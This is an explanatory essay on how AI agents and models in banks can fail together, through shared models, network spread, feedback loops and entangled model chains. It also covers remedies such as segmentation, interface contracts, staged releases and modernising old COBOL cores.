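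Nagaraj and Lee measure a fleet's risk by expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst outcomes. The parameter τ sets how bad an outcome must be to count, so with τ = 0.95 the average covers the worst 5% of cases.

Suppose a faulty update to the shared model causes 100 units of harm per agent and has a 1% chance of happening in any month. Each agent also makes unrelated mistakes, which cause μ units of harm a month on average. In a large fleet these mistakes even out, so the average harm per agent is close to μ in an ordinary month and close to 100 + μ in a month with a faulty update.

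The months with a faulty update all fall within the worst 5% of months and make up one-fifth of that group. Expected shortfall is therefore (1/5)(100 + μ) + (4/5)μ = 20 + μ, compared with an ordinary expected loss of 1 + μ.

In general, if M is the harm from the shared fault and p is its probability, expected shortfall tends to M·p/(1 − τ) + μ as the fleet grows, provided that p is no larger than 1 − τ. This limit does not depend on the number of agents, because adding agents averages out their separate mistakes but does not reduce the harm from a common shock, such as a fault they all share.

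Nagaraj and Lee check the formula by simulating up to 2,048 agents, and the results differ from it by less than 1%. This confirms the algebra but does not show how often real agents fail together. In another of their simulations, pooling agents reduces risk even when they share a model. A single agent needs protection against $2,245 of loss. The figure per agent falls to $153 in a fleet of 256 independent agents and to $782 in a fleet of 256 agents on one model. The shared model makes the fleet about five times as risky as one with independent agents, but the figure per agent is still about two-thirds lower than for a single agent.

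The paper's parameters are explicitly illustrative, and p is the hardest to estimate. A firm may have seen only one fleet-wide failure, or none. A bank that had gone 100 months without one could not confidently rule out a monthly probability as high as 3%, since at that rate 100 months would still pass without a failure about one time in twenty. At 3%, expected shortfall in the example would be 60 + μ instead of 20 + μ. The theory gives banks a good reason to look for shared faults, but they cannot use it to decide how much to spend on avoiding them.

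### How a fault spreads through links

A fault can also start in one agent and spread to others through shared tools, files or login credentials. Nagaraj and Lee model this as a random network in which each agent has c links on average and each link passes on the fault with probability q. Early on, each affected agent passes the fault to an average of β = cq further agents. The fault dies out after reaching a few agents if β is below 1, but may reach a large share of the fleet if β is above 1.

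An agent stays unaffected only if none of its links to affected agents passes on the fault. In a large random network, the probability of this is e^(−βS), where S is the share of agents affected in a large outbreak. Therefore, S = 1 − e^(−βS).

With six links per agent and a 25% chance of transmission, β is 1.5 and the equation gives an S of about 58%. S is also the chance that a fault starting in a randomly chosen agent becomes a large outbreak rather than dying out early.

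Nagaraj and Lee consider two remedies. The first is segmentation, which divides the fleet into parts so that a fault in one cannot reach the others. The second is to make faults less likely to spread, for instance by using different models, so that whatever breaks one agent may not break its neighbour.

| Arrangement | β | Share of all agents in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Six links each, 25% transmission | 1.5 | About 58% |
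| Four isolated segments, six links each within a segment | 1.5 | About 15% |
| Six links each, 15% transmission | 0.9 | No large outbreak |
| Four segments made by cutting links, leaving about 1.5 links each | About 0.4 | No large outbreak |

The second and fourth rows differ because the 15% figure assumes that each agent still has six links inside its own segment. If a bank instead cut every link between segments in a randomly connected fleet, it would remove about three-quarters of all links, and β would fall well below 1. Segmentation could therefore work better than the 15% figure suggests, but real agents probably have most of their links within their own department, so cutting the others would remove a smaller share.

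The 15% cap also applies only to a fault that starts in one place, because segmentation works by limiting spread from agent to agent. If a supplier sends the same faulty update to all four segments, an outbreak can begin in each, and the total can return to 58%.

Agents that write to one another create a second set of links. An agent might act on a bad instruction because another agent sent it, even though no file or credential passed between them. If technical links alone give β = 0.8 and messages add 0.4, the total is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches about 31% of the fleet. An engineer who checked only the technical links would judge the fleet safe. Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent that has acted on a bad message can then spread the fault by both routes. If it cannot, spread depends on the larger number, 0.8, and the fleet would be safe.

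Random links are a convenient assumption, but real company networks have hubs, such as a document store that every agent reads. A fault that reaches a hub can spread even when the average agent has few links, so a bank should not treat β = 0.9 as proof of safety. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the exact threshold depends on the shape of the network, although they expect some threshold to exist in most cases.

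### What different models can and cannot do

The most obvious remedy for shared dependence is to use models from several suppliers. How much this helps depends on which bad outcomes the bank wants to avoid. The table below extends the earlier example by dividing the agents equally among suppliers whose models fail independently. Each supplier has a 1% chance of a faulty update in any month. The harm figures exclude μ, the harm from unrelated mistakes.

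| Independent suppliers | Average harm when one fails | Average over the worst 5% of months | Average over the worst 1% of months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | About 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | About 22 |
| 10 | 10 | About 11 | About 14 |

Moving from one supplier to five does not change the average damage over the worst 5% of months. Each failure does a fifth of the damage, but failures happen about five times as often, and nearly all of them still fall within the worst 5%. The average over the worst 1%, however, drops from 100 to about 22. Using several suppliers therefore mainly helps a bank avoid a rare disaster, but makes small failures more frequent. This is often sensible, since a bank may survive five small failures more easily than one that stops all its lending.

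The table assumes that suppliers fail independently, which may be too optimistic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the joint failure of several models that developers trained on similar data or built in similar ways. Two lenders could buy from different companies and still get models that underrate the same borrowers. A procurement team can count suppliers but can rarely judge how different their models are, because few suppliers disclose enough about their training data.

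Using a variety of models also adds work, because each one needs its own tests, monitoring and staff who understand it. Banks already report much weaker knowledge of bought-in AI than of their own. Hagen's warning about spare components applies here. A bank with five poorly understood models may have replaced one large shared risk with several new interactions that nobody has examined.

Even models with nothing in common can move together if they respond to one another. Nagaraj and Lee first assume that each agent passes on a fixed fraction, λ, of the average harm among the others. If λ is 0.5, one unit of initial harm leads to another half unit, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. The general multiplier is 1/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.5 would double the expected shortfall in the earlier example from 20 + μ to 40 + 2μ.

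This multiplier amplifies a common shock but does not create one. If the agents' mistakes are unrelated, the multiplier raises the fleet's average harm, but in a large fleet that harm stays steady from month to month because the mistakes still average out.

The result changes if λ, the share of the other agents' average harm that each agent passes on, rises in bad conditions. In the paper's example, no agent shares a model, prompt or tool with any other, and each agent's own mistakes cause 0.15 units of harm on average. λ is 10% in ordinary periods and 60% in stressed ones, which occur 3% of the time. The fleet's average harm is then about 0.17 in ordinary periods and 0.38 in stressed ones. Over the worst 5% of periods it averages 0.29, however many agents there are. Using different models does not lower that figure, because the agents' harm rises and falls together only through the way they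 respond to each other.

Dividing the fleet into groups that respond only to their own members narrows the gap between the average over the worst periods and the overall average, but slowly. With 16 groups, the gap falls from about 0.12 to 0.02. The reduction also depends on the groups having their bad periods at different times, and a market-wide panic would hit them all together. A more direct remedy is to design agents that do not rely on each other more when they are short of time or evidence.

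We don't know whether agents behave this way. The paper cites a trading experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models copied others less than finance professionals had. Instructions to maximise profit changed the models' behaviour, and nobody has tested whether stress makes them copy more. But a bank can produce the same pattern with ordinary software. Suppose three different models normally use their own data but switch to the bank's internal credit score whenever the outside credit agency is unavailable. All three would depend on that score during an outage, but they would look independent in a test on an ordinary day.

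### Harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee's most disputable claim is that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of irreversible harm from a shared fault, because the harm has already happened by the time anyone detects it. A bank cannot recall an irrevocable payment or make leaked records private again. Setting capital aside can cover a financial loss, but it cannot restore a customer's privacy.

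They again calculate the average harm per agent over the worst periods. With many agents it tends to

θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c)·p/(1 − τ)

Here θ is the harm from one irreversible action. An agent has a chance φ₀ of taking such an action in an ordinary period and a higher chance φ during a shared fault that affects it. The fault can affect a share g of the agents, and preventive controls remove a fraction c of the extra risk. As before, p is the probability of the shared fault and τ sets how bad a period must be to count.

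In the paper's example, θ is 1, p is 3%, τ is 0.95, and the chance of the action rises from 1% to 50% during a shared fault. If the fault can affect every agent and there is no prevention, the result is about 0.30. Either releasing an update to only a tenth of the agents at first or using preventive controls that remove 90% of the extra risk would reduce it to about 0.04. Adding agents or improving monitoring would leave it at about 0.30.

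Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring makes no difference because they assume it acts only after the harm is done. They acknowledge that this conclusion weakens if a reviewer can stop some of the actions first.

Their single-agent example shows how good such a reviewer would need to be. An irreversible transfer costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of sessions, so the average loss over the worst 1% of sessions is at least $29,708. The example's limit is $2,500, and a reviewer would have to stop about 92% of these transfers to bring even that minimum within it. Most of the transfers are larger than $50,000, so the simulated average is $147,979, and the reviewer would have to stop about 98% of them to meet the limit. This is demanding but not impossible, at least for a small number of large payments that staff have time to check.

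The authors' case is stronger when volumes are large. In one of their simulations, a session has about a 0.066% chance of an irreversible disaster even after full-strength review. At that rate, a fleet handling a million sessions a year would have about 660 such disasters annually.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as prevention. Nagaraj and Lee include compulsory human approval when the agent cannot act without it, so a bank that holds large payments for a second signature is already doing what they recommend. They object to alerts and audits that come after the payment has gone. For each irreversible action, a bank needs to know whether the check comes before the action and whether the agent can bypass it. The answers will often depend on old payment software as much as on the agent.

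Most of the harm to the porter is reversible. The bank can reopen a declined application or refund interest it should not have charged, so late detection would still help. But more of the harm becomes permanent the longer a fault goes unnoticed, because an applicant who has already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate may be stuck with that loan, and the bank will probably never hear about it.

### From fleets of agents to unlike models in one bank

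Nagaraj and Lee write mainly about large numbers of similar agents. A large UK bank uses AI for dozens of different jobs, and one pricing model may matter more than 20 internal tools put together. Averages over an unlimited number of agents therefore describe such a bank poorly. With so few jobs of such unequal importance, even unrelated mistakes may not average out.

The common-shock result still applies best after this change, since it requires only a shared cause. A credit score, a middleware program or a customer database can supply data to models that have nothing else in common. If the middleware starts to turn missing incomes into zeros, the affordability rule may decline an applicant, a marketing model may stop sending offers, and a collections model may classify a borrower as unable to pay. These harms differ in kind and size but begin on the same day, and buying language models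 from different companies would not prevent them. In a bank with old infrastructure, the most important shared dependence may well be a data field rather than an AI model.

A practical version of the proposal would therefore start with the model inventory. Nagaraj and Lee suggest recording which underlying model, prompts, tools and credentials each agent uses, and rechecking every agent that uses a shared model when that model changes. A bank with old infrastructure would also need to record data feeds, conversion programs and fallback rules, and to list its models and fixed rules alongside its agents. It could then sort the inventory by shared component instead of by owner, and see how many decisions would go wrong if each component failed.

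The results on spread apply less well. Links between a bank's components mostly run one way, and engineers add them for a purpose, so a random network describes them poorly. Errors also change as they travel. If the document model reads the porter's income as £2,000 instead of £2,100, repayments rise from about 27% of income to 28%, the affordability rule still passes the application, and the error goes no further by that route. If it reads £210, the rule declines the loan. That link has no single transmission probability, because the outcome depends on the size of the error and how close the applicant is to the limit.

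The multiplier applies only where outputs are fed back as inputs. A one-way chain from a credit score to an interest rate has no such loop. The porter's repeated uploads do form a loop, but each round adds the same ten points to the fraud score, whereas in the paper each round of responses is smaller than the last. The formula would therefore give the wrong number for the porter's case, though the general warning about feedback still holds.

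Less sharing would not have prevented the porter's problem either. Even if the document model, the agent and the fraud model came from three suppliers, used separate data and never failed together, honest applicants with irregular pay would still lose out. To prevent that, the bank would have to break the connection between the agent's letters and the fraud score, or change how one component responds to it.

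## The case for separating or rebuilding the systems

The porter lost the loan because the bank had connected an agent's letters to a fraud score without anyone noticing. Supporters of a third approach treat this as an engineering fault. They argue that a bank can reduce the number of ways its components might affect one another and make the remaining ones visible in the software, even though it will never predict them all.

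A large UK bank with 39 models has 741 possible pairs to check. If it divided the models into four groups of nine or ten and let each pair of groups exchange data only through a single guarded interface, it would have 171 pairs and six interfaces to check, or 177 items. Faults could still cross an interface, so each one would need careful study, but a team could realistically finish that work. The bank also wouldn't need to predict which fault would occur.

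### Fixing what an output means

An interface contract is an agreement between the team that produces an output and the teams that use it, written so that software can check it. For the porter's income, the contract might define the field as average monthly pay after tax over the last three months, in pounds, with a permitted range and a separate code for "unknown". A program at the boundary checks every message and passes any that break the contract to a person.

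This would stop several ordinary faults. A zero that the middleware had substituted for an unknown income would fall outside the permitted range, as would a monthly income of £210,000. The engineers who maintain the affordability rule would also learn that the income figure is after tax, even if the rule's original design document no longer exists.

A contract would help less with the confidence figure. It could require a number between 0 and 1, but both versions of the document model already produce one. A stricter contract could require that when the model reports 90% confidence, its estimate is within 5% of the true income nine times in ten. The new version would probably meet that standard better than the old one. The bank could instead limit how often confidence may be low, say to 10% of applications a month. That limit might flag the new release, but it would also be exceeded whenever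 many seasonal workers applied, and after enough false alarms someone would raise it. Contracts work well for specifying formats and units, but less well for specifying what a statistical figure means, because that depends on who applies as well as on the software.

The most useful contract here would cover the upload count, whose meaning changed when an agent began asking for documents. If the contract had limited the count to uploads the bank did not request, the porter's fraud score would have stayed at 35. But someone would have had to think of that distinction, and the fraud team would have had to retrain its model.

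Versioning the outputs lets each team choose when a change takes effect. The data-science team publishes the new confidence figure alongside the old one, and each system that uses it switches after its own tests. The agent would have kept using the old figure until the operations team was ready. But that team would test letters and replies, and would probably find nothing wrong. Nobody would ask the fraud team to test anything, because its model doesn't use the confidence figure. Versioning would therefore have given investigators a clear starting date and delayed the porter's problem, but not prevented it. The bank would also have to run two models for a while, and a supplier may decide how long the old one stays available.

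A bank can also refuse to release an output to any system that has not registered for it. The output's owner approves each system for a stated purpose, and a gateway blocks the rest. The register then serves as a dependency graph that updates without manual editing, at least for data that passes through the gateway. Old batch jobs are a weak point because they often write files to shared folders that many programs can open. The register would also miss information that passes through the applicant unless the bank recorded where replies to the agent's letters arrive.

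### Keeping groups of components apart

Isolation goes further by giving each group of components its own database, credentials and computers. The porter's loop would disappear if the document model and the agent were in one group, the fraud model were in another, and no upload data passed between the groups.

Isolation would also deprive the bank of useful information. Suppose ten of its 1,000 monthly applicants forge documents, and the upload count helps the fraud model catch eight of them instead of six. Isolation would let through two more forged applications for £8,000 loans, which could cost the bank up to £16,000 a month. In return, the bank would stop turning away honest applicants with irregular pay. The fraud team may well object if the bank judges it only on forgeries. A good contract would preserve much of the signal by letting unrequested uploads cross the boundary, so isolation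 works better with one than on its own.

Shared vendors also cross these boundaries, which is the main limit on segmentation in Nagaraj and Lee's mathematics. Banks may not anticipate a vendor's faulty update. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* examined more than a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. It found that most firms did not track third-party changes effectively, although those changes caused 22% of the third-party incidents that firms reported to the regulator that year. This evidence concerns ordinary software, not interacting AI, but vendors deliver AI updates in much the same way.

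### Testing and releasing the whole chain

To test a new component on past cases, a bank saves a month of applications and the answers that outside agencies gave at the time. It sets the test system's clock to the original dates, runs the overnight jobs in order, and passes each application through every component to a final decision. It does this once with the current components and again with the new one, then lists the applications whose outcome changed. An agent built on a language model may act differently each time, so the bank needs several runs to separate the new component's effect from chance.

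Such a test would expose a misplaced decimal point or an unexpected change in interest rates. It would miss the porter's problem unless the bank added simulated applicants to reply to the extra letters. A simulated applicant who answered every letter with equally uneven payslips would go from 35 to 65 and reveal the fault, but one who gave up after the first letter would not. The test's reliability therefore depends on the bank's assumptions about how people behave.

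Firms told the FCA that automated end-to-end testing was the "gold standard" but not always possible. Even a well-funded bank can struggle to build a realistic copy of its systems. When Commonwealth Bank of Australia moved its core to the cloud, 54 crews took part in testing, and unstable test environments were a recurring problem, according to CommBank's *Align, focus and believe* (2026).

After testing, a bank can release the new version gradually through a canary release, sending it perhaps 10% of applications at first and raising the share as confidence grows. If something goes wrong, the bank rolls back to the old version.

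The FCA's data give this practice some support. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, and 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Review committees approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none all year. This weakens the case for relying mainly on committees, although teams may submit only changes that are ready. The sample had only 23 firms, and those with better engineers may both release more often and fail less. Firms that made more use of DevOps, which brings development and operations teams together and can speed up releases, had a slightly higher failure rate, but the FCA drew no firm conclusion because of the sample size.

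In a gradual release, large faults are easier to detect than small ones. The porter's bank declines 200 of its 1,000 monthly applicants. Suppose the new document model would add 30 declines a month, all among 60 applicants with irregular pay, 12 of whom the bank would have declined anyway. In a 10% trial, the bank would expect 23 declines instead of 20, but chance alone often moves that number by four. If it split a month's applications evenly between the old and new versions, it would expect 100 declines with the old and 115 with the new, a gap that could still be chance. With the same split, it would need about three months of applications before the expected gap was twice the typical chance variation.

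The problem would be obvious within a month if the bank looked only at applicants with irregular pay. If these applicants were split evenly between the two versions, the bank would decline about six of 30 under the old version and 21 of 30 under the new one. But it would have to know to check this group.

Rolling back would restore the old document model, but the porter's file would still contain three rounds of uploads, and the fraud score would stay at 65 until someone corrected the count.

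### Limits on what the agent can do

A bank can also limit what an agent's credentials allow. The porter's agent might have permission to read the list of missing papers and send letters from approved templates, with at most two requests per application. It could not change an income figure or close a file. The software would save the previous value whenever the agent changed a record, so that staff could restore it, and a person would have to approve any action that was hard to undo.

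A limit of two requests would keep the porter from losing the loan, but a fraud score of 55 would still increase the interest rate. The bank can't take back a letter it has sent, but if the software marks which uploads followed a request, a clerk can remove those uploads from the count and have the bank recalculate the score and the rate.

Banks also have to decide how to divide work among agents. In Gupta's interview, Lawrence Wan of the Bank of Montreal advises against giving agents overlapping functions. If a bank with several types of electronic payment built four agents that could all handle the same type, it would be unclear which agent to use. Wan is also cautious about agents that communicate with one another, because even one unpredictable system is difficult to work with.

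Deloitte's *AI Architecture in Banking* gives a hypothetical example in which an anti-money-laundering agent and a credit agent reach conflicting conclusions about one customer and both act. A shared program that decides which agent acts first could prevent this. It might not help in the porter's case, because the agent and the fraud model there have different jobs and never give conflicting instructions.

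### Four ways to treat the old core

All these measures are easier to apply to software that engineers understand and can change. A bank with an old core banking system has roughly four options.

| Option | What happens to the old core | Effect on the loan application | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add AI on top | It stays as it is | The agent collects papers faster | Old balances, hidden rules and a new path through the applicant |
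| Wrap the core | It stays behind new interfaces | Income and balances arrive with units and dates | The 35% rule in old code, and some day-old data |
| Replace it piece by piece | It shrinks over several years | The affordability rule moves to a program that analysts can read | Two sets of records during the change, with translation between them |
| Replace it at once | The bank retires it | Every component can use the same current record | The risk of losing a rule that nobody had found |

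None of these would have saved the porter's loan by itself, because the loop did not involve the core system. A bank could spend heavily on a new ledger and then reconnect the same components to it. This is the main weakness in the case for rebuilding, at least as a remedy for interactions between models.

Adding AI on top is the quickest option. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes an employee who reads a balance on a decades-old terminal and types it into a newer web form. An AI system that can operate the old software gives banks an alternative to replacing it or connecting systems one by one. It could also weaken the controls described above, because an agent that uses a clerk's login may appear in the bank's register as a clerk rather than as a new consumer of the data.

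The Kansas City Fed's *Core Banking Systems and Options for Modernization* compares the other three options. Wrapping connects a newer system to the old core through programmed interfaces. It is often less risky than replacing components because the old core and its data stay in place, although the bank may have to maintain more than one core. Thoughtworks objects that a well-designed interface cannot make up for a slow core that works in batches. In the loan example, an interface could date the porter's balance so that downstream components could detect that it was from the previous night, but it could not make the balance current.

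### What bank programmes have cost

Zions, a US regional bank with about $90 billion in assets, replaced its core banking system piece by piece. Jennifer Smith, its chief technology and operations officer, recalls in American Banker's *Jennifer Smith reflects on Zions Bank's 10 year core transformation* that the bank had planned to run three conversions in parallel but found this too complicated. It began instead with the smallest, a consumer lending portfolio of about $4 billion.

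Before changing its deposit system, Zions ran thousands of simulations. It then operated the old and new systems at the same time and moved branches across one by one, according to the Kansas City Fed. Running two ledgers side by side is a powerful test because each balance has one right answer, so any mismatch is a fault. The same test is less conclusive for models, because two fraud models can reasonably give different scores and the applicant responds only to the system in use.

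The work took more than a decade, according to American Banker's *The Most Powerful Women in Banking Top Team 2024* (2024). In July 2024, chief executive Harris Simmons told investors that the final major conversion was complete. Loans and deposits now share one data model, meaning one set of definitions for their records, and the system can detect fraud and correct errors in real time (MarketBeat's *Zions Bancorporation, N.A. Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024). A shared data model should reduce the number of places where middleware can change a figure's meaning, but it also makes more components depend on the same definitions.

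Full replacement is rarer. The Kansas City Fed calls it the riskiest and most expensive option, which can take up to several years and cost from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars. One of the Fed's examples is Seattle Bank, which has a single branch and $650 million in assets.

A large bank can spend much more. In 2008 Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to replace its core banking system over four years for A$580 million. It added A$150 million in 2009 to include two subsidiaries, and later extended the programme by a year and raised the total to A$1.1 billion (Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket*). Even allowing for the subsidiaries, the cost rose by about half. The bank replaced the whole core but moved its accounts in stages. Its chief executive, Ian Narev, said technology investment had helped raise productivity (Finextra's *CBA reaps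 the benefits of $1.1 billion technology upgrade programme*), though the bank was also cutting costs at the time.

By 2026, sixteen years after installing that core, CommBank had moved it to the cloud because it needed more modern infrastructure. The migration took 18 months, after several years of evaluation. The bank planned three rehearsals and held five. It had allowed eight hours for the final switch and was fully offline for three. A single team also replaced eight that had each watched their own dashboards, which could help staff spot interactions. The bank did not replace the core itself, and this account is the bank's own.

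The two banks mostly describe gains in speed, productivity and reliability, not fewer bad interactions between models. Even on these broader measures, results across the industry seem mixed. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The Voice of the Makers* (2025) reports that fewer than half of chief information officers saw substantial improvements in efficiency, customer experience or the ability to innovate from modernising their core systems. IBM sells modernisation services, so it has little reason to understate the benefits.

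### Using AI to read and convert old code

AI could make rebuilding cheaper. Much old banking software is written in COBOL, a programming language that fewer and fewer people know. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) argues that rebuilding projects stalled because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI reverses this. Anthropic sells such tools, but the difficulty of understanding old code is real. Gökhan Gökçay, the technology chief at the Turkish bank Akbank, told the IBM Institute for Business Value that banking teams in some cases no longer fully know the rules in their own systems.

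In a trial, a US life insurer gave Thoughtworks 20,000 lines of code for changing a policy's beneficiary, but hidden dependencies soon expanded the job to 160,000 lines. Thoughtworks' *Beyond the mainframe* reports that the trial took four weeks instead of the planned eight and reached 80% accuracy in understanding the code. That accuracy is useful for exploring a system, but experts would still have a lot to check before anyone switched off the original.

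Automated code conversion has improved quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.1 Sol model scored 97.9% on a test of converting COBOL programs to newer languages without changing what they do. The same model scored 86.6% with less computation for reasoning. OpenAI says that live systems still need expert review and tests against the bank's own rules and dependencies, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs*.

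The same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did less well on Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), which has ten COBOL programs and 30 in modern languages and checks each conversion with hidden tests. It passed 65% of the tests overall, and the benchmark's weighting implies a score of about 70% on the COBOL programs. The best overall score was just under 70%. Some of the COBOL programs imitate whole operational systems, with batch jobs, terminal screens and stored records, so they may be closer to a bank's problem than a test of separate programs. Vals AI has since replaced this version with one that uses revised tests.

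Costly mistakes are possible even with a high score. Factory's *Legacy-Bench*, from a company that sells coding agents, explains that COBOL faults are often hard to notice because the program runs and its output looks correct. Exame's *OpenAI avança nos códigos antigos que ainda movem bancos* (2026) gives the example of a conversion that rounds amounts where the original cut off the extra digits. If a monthly interest payment came to £1.239, the old program would pay £1.23 and the new one £1.24. Across ten million accounts, the average difference of half a penny would add up to about £50,000 a month.

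No method can establish, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave the same way. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) therefore describes a system that combines several checkers, each for different aspects of a translation. Engineers may still be able to prove that two particular programs match, but they first have to decide which behaviour to preserve. Some of the old program's oddities may be mistakes that other systems now rely on.

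A perfect conversion would also preserve bad interactions. The affordability rule would pass and fail the same applications in Java as it did in COBOL, and the porter would still receive three letters. In Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI speeds up mainframe modernisation, but human experts remain key*, Manjunath Bhat of the research firm Gartner sees little value in converting code without changing how the system fits together. Bhat recommends separate components that teams can test and release independently, which limits the damage from any one change. AI can also help earlier in the work by showing which parts of the old code depend on one another and which would be riskiest to move.

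## Can sound models make a faulty system?

The porter's case is an invented example in which honest applicants lose out even though every component works as its owners intended. If real systems rarely behave like this, a bank could keep validating its models one at a time and would have much less reason to map, diversify or separate them.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by engineers at Google, makes the best-known argument that checking each model separately is not enough. It describes how systems that use machine learning become costly and risky to change. The paper draws on experience and reports no experiments, so it explains how harm can arise but does not measure how often it does. Later researchers have tested parts of the argument, mostly outside banking.

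### Entanglement

Entanglement means that changing one model or input changes how others perform. Sculley and colleagues sum it up as "changing anything changes everything". It can start within a single model. Suppose a credit model uses income and years in the current job, and the bank starts recording income more accurately. A retrained version may give more weight to income and less to years in the job, even though nobody changed the job data. When one model's output is another's input, the same kind of shift spreads to models run by other teams.

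Engineers can usually replace an ordinary program without such effects because they can write down what it must do. For example, any program that calculates interest correctly will work. Machine learning is most useful where nobody can write the rule down, so a downstream team has no full specification to rely on. Its model adapts to the upstream model's outputs, including the mistakes. Sculley and colleagues give the example of an input that has long been badly calibrated. The model that uses it has probably adjusted to the error, so correcting the input without warning can suddenly change the model's results.

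### Two errors that cancel

A second hypothetical bank has an affordability rule that requires applicants to have a monthly surplus (income minus spending) of at least £300. One model estimates income and another estimates spending. Both estimates are £200 too high, so the errors cancel and the surplus is right. If the data-science team then corrects only the income model, the estimated surplus becomes £200 too low, and the rule wrongly rejects applicants whose true surplus is at least £300 but less than £500.

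| | True figure | Both models too high | Only income corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | £2,100 | £2,300 | £2,100 | £2,100 |
| Monthly spending | £1,700 | £1,900 | £1,900 | £1,700 |
| Surplus | £400 | £400 | £200 | £400 |
| Decision | Pass | Pass | Refuse | Pass |

The income model is now exactly right, but the rule understates every surplus by £200. The bank therefore refuses every applicant whose true surplus is at least £300 but less than £500, even though they all qualify. The data-science team can prove that its model has improved and has no particular reason to look at refusals.

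A model that learns from repayment records could adjust to this change. Suppose it gives each applicant a score of a + b × surplus. If every surplus falls by £200, retraining raises a by 200b, which returns every score to its previous value. A fixed rule can't be retrained, so the £300 limit stays in the old code until an engineer finds and changes it.

Lowering the limit to £100 would restore the right decisions for now, but once somebody corrected the spending model, the bank would start lending to people with a true surplus of only £100. Sculley and colleagues suggest learning such thresholds from data, so that they adjust when the models change. That suits a fraud cut-off better than an affordability limit, which is partly a decision about how much hardship the bank is willing to risk causing borrowers.

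Someone who favours validating each model separately could fairly reply that the spending model was faulty all along and that a validator should have caught it. If the bank had corrected both models on the same day, nobody would have suffered. The example therefore shows only that repairing models one at a time can make the system worse before making it better. This is narrower than the lesson usually drawn from it, but it still matters because different teams usually review and release their models on different dates.

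### Corrections stacked on corrections

Banks can also build such dependence on purpose. When an existing model nearly fits a new task, the quickest solution is often to train a second model that takes the first one's output and learns a small adjustment to it. Sculley and colleagues call a series of such models a correction cascade.

Suppose a bank's main credit model puts the default risk of self-employed applicants at 6% when it is really 8%. The small-business team adds two percentage points. Later, the online team finds that the adjusted figure is one point too high for people who apply online and subtracts it. A self-employed online applicant gets 6 + 2 − 1 = 7%, which is correct. If the data-science team then corrects the main model to 8%, the same applicant gets 8 + 2 − 1 = 9%, and a bank that refuses anyone above 8% will wrongly reject the applicant.

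A team that improves its model might see the final results get worse and keep the old one. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock, since no team can improve its own part without harming the whole. To escape it, teams have to retrain the adjustments in order, which takes more work with every layer. Sculley and colleagues recommend giving the main model enough information to distinguish the cases itself, or building a separate model.

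Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tested something similar on a system that captions photographs. One component lists the objects and activities in the picture, a second writes possible captions, and a third picks the best. Online workers corrected one component's output, the researchers ran the remaining components on the corrected version, and other workers rated the captions.

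In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first component wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the second component rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. But such cases were exceptions. Across 1,000 images, the simulated repairs improved results by 18% for the first component, 3% for the second and 27% for the third. The designers had expected repairs to the first component to help more than repairs to the third.

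A bank could use this method before building a better income model. Clerks could enter the correct income for a few hundred past applications, and engineers could run the rest of the chain on those figures. At the second bank, the wrong refusals would show up immediately.

Recent work on chains of language models describes the same difficulty. *Optimas* (2025) notes that well-tuned components may still work poorly together, because an upstream component may have no information about which inputs suit the next one. *TextResNet* (2026) describes downstream components that invent fixes for problems caused by earlier steps. Both papers propose methods for tuning the whole chain, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious. Even so, researchers still have to design around it a decade after Sculley and colleagues described it.

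### Users nobody registered

A model's owner can warn downstream teams only if the owner knows who they are. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge, often by reading it from a file or log. They add that engineers under deadline pressure will use the most convenient data they can find.

At the second bank, the marketing department might read the nightly income file and offer a premium account to anyone above £2,200. After the correction, an applicant who earns £2,100 no longer gets the offer. Losing the offer does little harm, but the correction could matter a great deal if the collections department used the same file to set repayment plans. A validator who examined the income model thoroughly would find neither use, because nothing in the model or its documents mentions them.

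There is little evidence on how common this is. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) examined 2,928 software systems, classified a random sample of 160 by hand and studied 26 applications closely. It found extensive but unstructured reuse of models and four patterns in which models interact. However, many of the systems were prototypes, and a bank with an approval process should have better records. It is uncertain whether banks do, because many banking leaders report language models outside formal governance.

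### When retraining does not repair the damage

Retraining can fail to fix a problem even when fixed rules are not the cause, as *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed. The paper represents a system as a dependency graph of models, without loops. Teams train their models separately, while each model's test data and error measure stay the same.

A self-defeating improvement occurs when a new version of an upstream model does better on its own test but at least one downstream model does worse on its test, even after its team has retrained it. If L is test error, v the upstream model, w the downstream model, and v′ and w′ the new versions, then

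L(v′) ≤ L(v) but L(w′) > L(w)

To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. The percentages below are invented.

| Decisions made with | Share wrong | Gap from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The best possible use of all the original data | 4% | |
| The best possible use of the upstream model's output | 6% | 2 points: upstream error |
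| The best downstream model of the type the team uses | 7% | 1 point: downstream approximation error |
| The downstream model the team actually trained | 10% | 3 points: downstream estimation error |

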